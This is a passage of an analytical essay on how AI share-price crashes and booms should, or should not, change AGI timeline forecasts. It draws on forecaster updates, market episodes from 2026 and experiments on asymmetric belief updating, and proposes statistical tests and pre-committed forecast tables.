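| First half of 2026: Micron gains 244% | Memory shortage; demand for AI | Slightly sooner | Slightly sooner | Metaculus: April 2033 in February, September 2032 in March |
| July 2026: chip index falls 12% in two sessions | Move into software shares; profit-taking | Little or no change | Little or no change | AI Futures Project: slightly sooner by August; no Metaculus reading |
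| 5 November 2026: Nasdaq falls 5.52% | Midterm elections | No change | Later | AI Futures Project: much sooner; no Metaculus reading |
| 20 November 2026: Nasdaq falls 5.28% | Elections; debt; Nvidia's leadership | Little or no change | Later | Legg: sooner by late November; no Metaculus reading |
| 23 November 2026: Nasdaq-100 gains more than 6% | Huang's reinstatement | Little or no change | Little or no change | No Metaculus reading |

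The autumn of 2026 is enough to show that AI shares can fall sharply even when AI itself isn't disappointing. The DeepSeek episode shows that good news about the technology can plausibly cause a fall.

The six market moves in the table can't establish how much evidence a typical crash or boom provides. If capability news accounts for a tenth of the variance in share prices, the correlation between the two is about 0.32. A researcher would need roughly 75 independent moves, each with a good measure of what people had learned about AI, for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. Three of the six moves also happened within three weeks of each other.

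These moves also made headlines, and four of the six are falls. Journalists usually look for an explanation the same day, when a dramatic story is easier to find than a forced sale by a hedge fund. Estimating how rises and falls differ would require choosing the dates by a fixed rule, such as every week in which the chip index moved more than 10%, and recording the AGI forecast before and after each one.

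## How forecasters respond to market news in practice

AGI forecasters rarely cite share prices when they explain why they changed their forecasts. They mostly cite measurements of what AI can do, and sometimes what AI companies earn or plan to invest.

### The reasons forecasters give

In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. However, 11% of participants lowered their answer by more than one level, compared with 15% who raised it by that much. Both groups had seen the same nine months of share prices, so they either drew different conclusions from the market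 or relied on other evidence.

The institute's summary gives the panel's AGI dates (2047 for the median superforecaster and 2050 for the median expert) but doesn't mention share prices, and it leaves the panelists' reasons to a separate analysis. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of panelists' written reasons to find what lay behind fast and slow forecasts. Searching the same text for references to share prices would show how often experts say they use them.

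The panel's median expert had also given a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven famous mathematics problems. An expert who gave 60% should therefore have been at 100% on that question by the end of November 2026, regardless of how the Nasdaq moved. It is less clear how much an AGI forecast should move in response.

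In its April update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland had shortened their estimates of how long AI's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting early automation.

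The August update came closer to using market information. Lifland and colleagues combined three ways of predicting an automated coder, one of which extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points of improvement on an index of AI capabilities, so they estimated how much revenue a company would have when its AI could replace its programmers. Investors watch revenue too, but it can rise while share prices fall. In November 2026 Nvidia reported results far above analysts' predictions and still lost nearly half its value in just over a month, according to Hindustan Times' *How much more air can come out of the AI trade?*

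Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, also noted that he had become more optimistic about AI capital spending since December, when the team last updated the model's input data. More expected funding is a reason to forecast an earlier date. By the same-sign rule, a cut in expected spending should have made his date later.

A reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had affected the August forecast. It hadn't, because the forecasters already expected increasingly powerful models every few months. Investors likewise have little reason to revalue a company when it reports a profit that everyone expected.

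The summary of the November update, published during the sell-off, lists several methods, including extrapolations of how much AI speeds up programmers and how much research Anthropic has automated. Their estimates for the arrival of an AI that could replace human researchers range from February 2027 to mid-2028. None of the methods uses share prices, and Naam's criticism of such forecasts didn't rest on share prices either.

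thezvi thought that many of the November revisions were late corrections, since the AI companies had already described how fast their research was going. If that is right, slow reactions to direct evidence were a bigger problem than mistakes about share prices. The stated reasons may also be incomplete. A forecaster who feels gloomy after a crash might read the next benchmark result more sceptically without realising why.

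Another of the project's methods requires revisions in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with the scenario they had published in April 2025, which they could no longer adjust to suit the results. In February they estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

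Even with this method, equal surprises change dates by unequal amounts. If the scenario puts a milestone 24 months away, reaching it takes 32 months at 75% of the scenario's pace, about 27 months at 90%, and 40 months at 60%. A gain of 15 percentage points from 75% therefore brings the milestone about five months closer, while an equal loss delays it by eight.

The AI Futures Project also knows that its uncertainty is lopsided. In an exchange with a reader, it predicted that news pointing to an early AGI date would probably make its forecasts more confident, while news pointing to a late date might make them less confident by spreading the probability over more years.

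### How forecasting methods use markets

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, treats the amount large technology companies invest as an implicit forecast, which it calls a market weight signal. These companies were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, while the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

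The review gives three reasons for caution in treating AI investment as evidence that AGI is near. The companies that make the boldest claims about AGI are often the ones that invest the most, so their spending and their claims aren't independent evidence. They may invest because they fear falling behind a competitor, even if they don't think AGI is near. And a few very rich companies with few other attractive investments might spend enormous sums on AI without much conviction about when AGI will arrive.

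The caveat about competition implies that spending cuts should move forecasts more than increases, though the review doesn't mention this. If rivalry pushes companies to spend more almost regardless of what they believe, an increase is weak evidence, but a cut is strong evidence because it goes against that pressure. Suppose companies have a 95% chance of raising spending if AGI is near and an 85% chance if it is far. A forecaster who starts with a 40% probability that AGI is near would move to about 43% after an increase and to 18% without one. A cut is strong evidence only if the company had a choice. Microsoft's cut in autumn 2026 resulted from late deliveries, not a change of opinion.

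Spending plans and share prices also don't always move together, as when Alphabet's shares fell but Google kept its spending plan. Anyone who uses "the market" as evidence should decide in advance which of the two they mean. Otherwise they can pick whichever supports the view they already hold.

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) recommends watching four indicators: research breakthroughs, the performance of new products, the use of AI across the economy, and financial markets. Korinek calls research perhaps the most direct indicator. Investors who expect AGI should put more money into AI, bid up the shares of companies that would benefit, and perhaps push up interest rates. Korinek acknowledges that markets are noisy and prone to booms and busts, but considers them a useful complement to the other three indicators because prices reflect expectations about the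 future.

Every item on that list is a rise, and Korinek doesn't discuss what a forecaster should conclude when shares fall, or how much weight a rise deserves. If AGI's approach makes a run-up in share prices more likely, then a year without one must be at least slight evidence that AGI isn't approaching. The prediction about interest rates is also less well supported than it was in 2024, since yields have fallen around major model releases.

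The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asks panelists to predict technology companies' valuations, so it treats the market as something to forecast rather than as evidence. The institute could easily connect valuations to AGI timelines by asking panelists how likely a given valuation would be if AGI arrived by 2035, and how likely if it didn't. Dividing the first answer by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which almost nobody in the public debate states.

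### The argument over what a crash would prove

During the sell-off of autumn 2026, the price of the Nasdaq's companies fell to less than 20 times expected earnings by late November, according to Hindustan Times. A year earlier, it had been more than 30 times.

Just before prices turned, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo pointed out that analysts expected the yearly operating cash flow of companies that sell AI to double between 2025 and 2028, to about $2.4 trillion, but expected much less growth at the companies that would have to buy it. Slok concluded that either the customers would earn far more than analysts expected or the sellers would earn less.

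If investors came to believe the second possibility, the crash may be some evidence about AI itself, because customers might be gaining little from a product that doesn't work very well. But the product might also work, and competition between the customers who bought it might have passed the savings on to consumers as lower prices. Investors can't tell from cash flow which of these happened. A forecast that ends in 2028 is also little evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2035.

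*Bubble or not, here are five predictions* (2026), a column published in The National a week after the election sell-off, takes the opposite view. It separates the question of whether investors are paying too much for AI companies from whether AI will transform the economy. It cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running an AI model of a given quality fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, a drop that a crash would not undo.

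The column doesn't say how a boom should change expectations, but if a $2.5 trillion loss is mostly noise, a $2.5 trillion gain must be too. The same applies to the $1.5 trillion valuation that Anthropic was hoping for at the time. People who would barely react to a crash can be consistent as long as they never cite record valuations as a sign that AGI is near.

Bouchard, who thinks a crash should discredit predictions of near-term AGI, wrote a post in late 2025 for people to read after the bubble popped. Bouchard feared that some forecasters would claim they had been right all along, for example by saying that concern about safety had held AI back. Others would postpone their date by a year or two and carry on as before. Bouchard doesn't object to postponing a date, but thinks that doing so repeatedly should prompt a forecaster to reconsider the whole argument.

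Bouchard thinks a boom should change AGI timeline forecasts very little, because investors are paying for ordinary products. One of the post's stronger claims was that generative AI could do little of practical or financial value for business customers, but a few months later Anthropic's coding agent alone was earning $2.5 billion a year. A forecaster who would have treated weak sales as evidence against AGI has to treat strong sales as evidence for it.

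Bouchard considered a bubble highly probable and expected it to pop eventually, so a crash couldn't be a large surprise to someone with that view. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance and a crash in the next few years an 80% chance. If a crash would lower their AGI forecast to 5%, then going without a crash must raise it to 30%, because 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. If the sceptic finds 30% absurd, they should plan to react less to a crash. A crash could still greatly surprise the people Bouchard was addressing, if they had thought it unlikely.

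Bouchard asked one commenter how likely it was that an AI bubble would pop within about five years, and how that would change the commenter's beliefs about near-term AGI. This is a good question that lacks only a third part, how those beliefs would change if no bubble popped.

Some people have bet on a crash. One participant in these discussions offered a bet at odds of one to seven, which would be profitable on average if a crash were more than 12.5% likely. The bettor put the chance of a crash that year at 40%, and defined a crash as a broad fall in investment or customer spending, since share prices can drop without either. Someone suggested cancelling the bet if the whole stock market crashed, so it would test only the economics of AI. But the bettor wanted to restrict AI companies and thought a crash would weaken them whatever its cause. The bet was therefore not about when AGI would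 arrive. The bettor expected to lose money if the boom continued, but did not promise to change any belief about AGI.

### Experiments on good and bad news

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people treat good and bad news differently, mostly with news about the participants themselves. In an experiment that David Eil and Justin Rao published in 2011, participants took an intelligence test or had others rate their looks, then estimated their rank in a group of ten. Three times, they learned whether they ranked above or below another member and revised their estimates.

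After good news, participants revised roughly as Bayes' rule requires. After bad news, they took little account of how strong the evidence was, and their revisions were much harder to predict. They also tended to avoid learning more after bad news. None of this happened in a control task in which the rank was a number with no personal meaning.

Markus Möbius, Muriel Niederle, Paul Niehaus and Tanya Rosenblat ran a larger experiment with 656 students. The students took an intelligence test and estimated the probability that they had scored in the top half. They then received four signals, each of which was right 75% of the time. Measured in log-odds, their estimates moved about 37% as far as they should have after a good signal and about 30% as far after a bad one.

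In this experiment, someone who starts at 50% should move to 75% after a good signal and to 25% after a bad one. At the students' average rates, they would move only to about 60% or 42%. The small difference between the two responses accumulates, so after ten good signals and ten bad ones, which should cancel out, the same person would be at about 68%. The bias was much weaker in a version unrelated to the students' own ability.

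The same market move can be good news for one AGI forecaster and bad news for another. A crash might please someone who fears that AGI will be dangerous, or someone who has spent years calling AI overhyped, but distress an AI company's employee whose savings are in its shares. If the bias carries over, it should push these people in different directions, so a panel's average could look balanced even if most of its members were biased. To detect the bias, a researcher would first have to record each forecaster's public position and investments.

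Money alone may not produce the bias. In a 2021 experiment, Kai Barron gave participants news that affected only their earnings and found no difference between their responses to good and bad news. Reputation seems a more likely cause, because a crash could hurt the reputation of someone who has publicly predicted AGI by 2030, even if they own no shares.

Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler studied how people respond to the strength of evidence instead of its direction. In their main experiment, participants knew the composition of two decks of cards, saw a card from one of them and estimated which deck it came from. They reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at evidence that should move a person from 50% to about 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The researchers found the same pattern in sports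 betting and financial markets.

This result probably carries over better, because it doesn't depend on anyone's pride, and most market moves are weak evidence about AGI. The curve that fits the card experiment is approximately:

actual shift in log-odds = 0.88 × (correct shift)^0.76

In the earlier example, a 40% fall in AI shares should lower a 50% forecast by 3.2 points, a shift of 0.13 in log-odds. On the curve, that corresponds to an actual shift of 0.18, so a forecaster who behaved like the participants would lower the forecast by 4.6 points. That forecaster would raise it by the same amount after an equally informative boom, so the reactions would be symmetrical but almost 50% larger than they should be.

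Forecasters face a harder task than these participants did. The students knew that each signal was right 75% of the time, and the card players could have calculated the exact answer. Nobody knows how strong a crash is as evidence about AGI timelines, so a forecaster who reacts strongly to one may have a defensible view of that strength rather than a bias.

### Two tests for uneven updating

Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the rule that movement should equal the reduction in uncertainty into a test that doesn't require knowing how strong the evidence was. A researcher calculates the total movement and the total reduction in uncertainty for many forecasts, then checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. Too little movement suggests that people are ignoring evidence.

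For example, the person who bet on a crash put its probability at 80%, 40%, 60% and 70% at various times. If all four figures referred to the same event and deadline, the squared changes add up to 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.21. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), rose from 0.16 to 0.21, so the bettor was less sure after these large changes than at the start. One record can't establish a bias, but the bettor agreed that the drop to 40% had been an overreaction.

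AGI forecasts are not well suited to this test because 300 experts forecasting the same event all respond to the same news, so their records are far from being 300 independent cases. Many questions that resolve within a year or two would work better, such as whether a model will reach a certain time horizon by December. The test also can't detect asymmetry directly, because a forecaster who overreacts to crashes and underreacts to booms could still have the right amount of movement in total.

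A regression could test the equal-size rule itself:

forecast revision = a + b × surprise rise + c × surprise fall

The revision is the monthly change in a forecaster's probability of AGI by a fixed year. A market fall counts as a negative number, and in each month either the rise or the fall is zero. The same-sign rule predicts that b and c are both positive, and the equal-size rule predicts that they are equal.

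The constant a matters as much as the other two. Suppose surprise returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10% a month, and a forecaster lowers their forecast by 0.1 points for each 1% fall but raises it by only 0.05 for each 1% rise. These reactions alone would lower the forecast by about 0.2 points a month on average. A consistent forecaster therefore needs an a of about 0.2, which means raising the forecast slightly in months when returns are close to what was expected. If a is zero, the forecast drifts down by an average of about 2.4 points a year for no reason.

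No published study appears to have run this regression on AGI forecasts. The closest work compares Metaculus forecasts with bond yields around model releases. A striking new model can move share prices and forecasts at once, so b and c would partly measure people's reactions to the model. The researcher would have to control for AI news, which is hard to measure.

The larger problem is that there is too little data. Suppose the correlation between returns and revisions is 0.32, as in the earlier example, and market falls move forecasts twice as much as rises of the same size. Having an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 1,750 monthly observations, or nearly 150 years of data. Adding forecasters would help only a little, because they all see the same returns.

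An experiment would be much quicker because it wouldn't have to wait for a crash. A survey could randomly split its panel into thirds and ask one group for its AGI forecasts assuming that AI shares rise by a certain amount over the next year, another assuming that they fall by the same amount, and the third assuming an ordinary year. This would measure how people expect to change their forecasts, which may differ from how they change them when prices are falling, though that difference would be interesting too.

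### Writing down the reactions in advance

Sarma and colleagues advise policymakers to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks. A forecaster can do the same with market moves in about an hour at the start of a year.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI, under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. They estimate the expected return of the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index for 2027. They call the year a boom if the index beats that return by more than 30 percentage points, a crash if it falls short by more than 30, and calm otherwise. Then they write down how likely each kind of year is and what their AGI forecast would be after it.

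| | Boom | Calm year | Crash | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this kind of year | 20% | 60% | 20% | |
| Forecast, first attempt | 42% | 40% | 30% | 38.4% |
| Forecast, second attempt | 42% | 41% | 35% | 40% |

Each figure in the first attempt looks reasonable, but their average is 1.6 points below today's forecast, so the forecaster has to change something. They could lower today's forecast to 38.4%, or keep the crash figure and raise either the boom figure to 50% or the calm figure to almost 43%. They could also decide that 30% was an overreaction to a crash, which is mostly what this forecaster does.

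The forecaster can't choose among these repairs by arithmetic alone, so they should ask what each implies about the probability of a crash. In the second attempt, a crash has a probability of 17.5% if AGI will arrive by 2035 (0.35 × 0.20 ÷ 0.40) and 21.7% if it won't (0.65 × 0.20 ÷ 0.60). That modest difference seems believable for an event with so many possible causes. In the first attempt, the probabilities were 15% and 23.3%, a larger difference that would need a better argument.

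The forecaster will usually know something about the cause by the end of the year, so it helps to divide the crash and boom figures in advance:

| Cause | Share of such years | Forecast after a crash | Forecast after a boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly news about AI capability | 25% | 23% | 48% |
| Mainly something else | 75% | 39% | 40% |
| Average | | 35% | 42% |

A crash caused by an election would then lower the forecast by only one point, to account for lost funding. The forecaster should look for the cause of a boom just as carefully. If they treat every crash as political and every boom as progress, the shares in the second column were wrong, and the error will be visible in their forecasting record after a few years.

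These tables ignore the chance that AGI arrives during 2027. If that chance is 2%, the year-end forecasts in cases where it doesn't arrive must average 38.8%, because 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 38.8% = 40%. For people with short timelines, this matters more than market news. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance in 2027 and a 60% chance by 2035 should expect to forecast about 43% if the year ends without it, even if AI shares have risen sharply.

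The plan also shows how much market news should move the forecast in total. With the second attempt's figures, the expected squared change over the year is 0.00064. If a forecaster moved two points up or down every month in response to share prices, their squared monthly changes would add up to 0.0048, more than seven times as much. To justify that much movement, they would need to have learned something during the year besides chip share prices, and they should be able to write down what it was.
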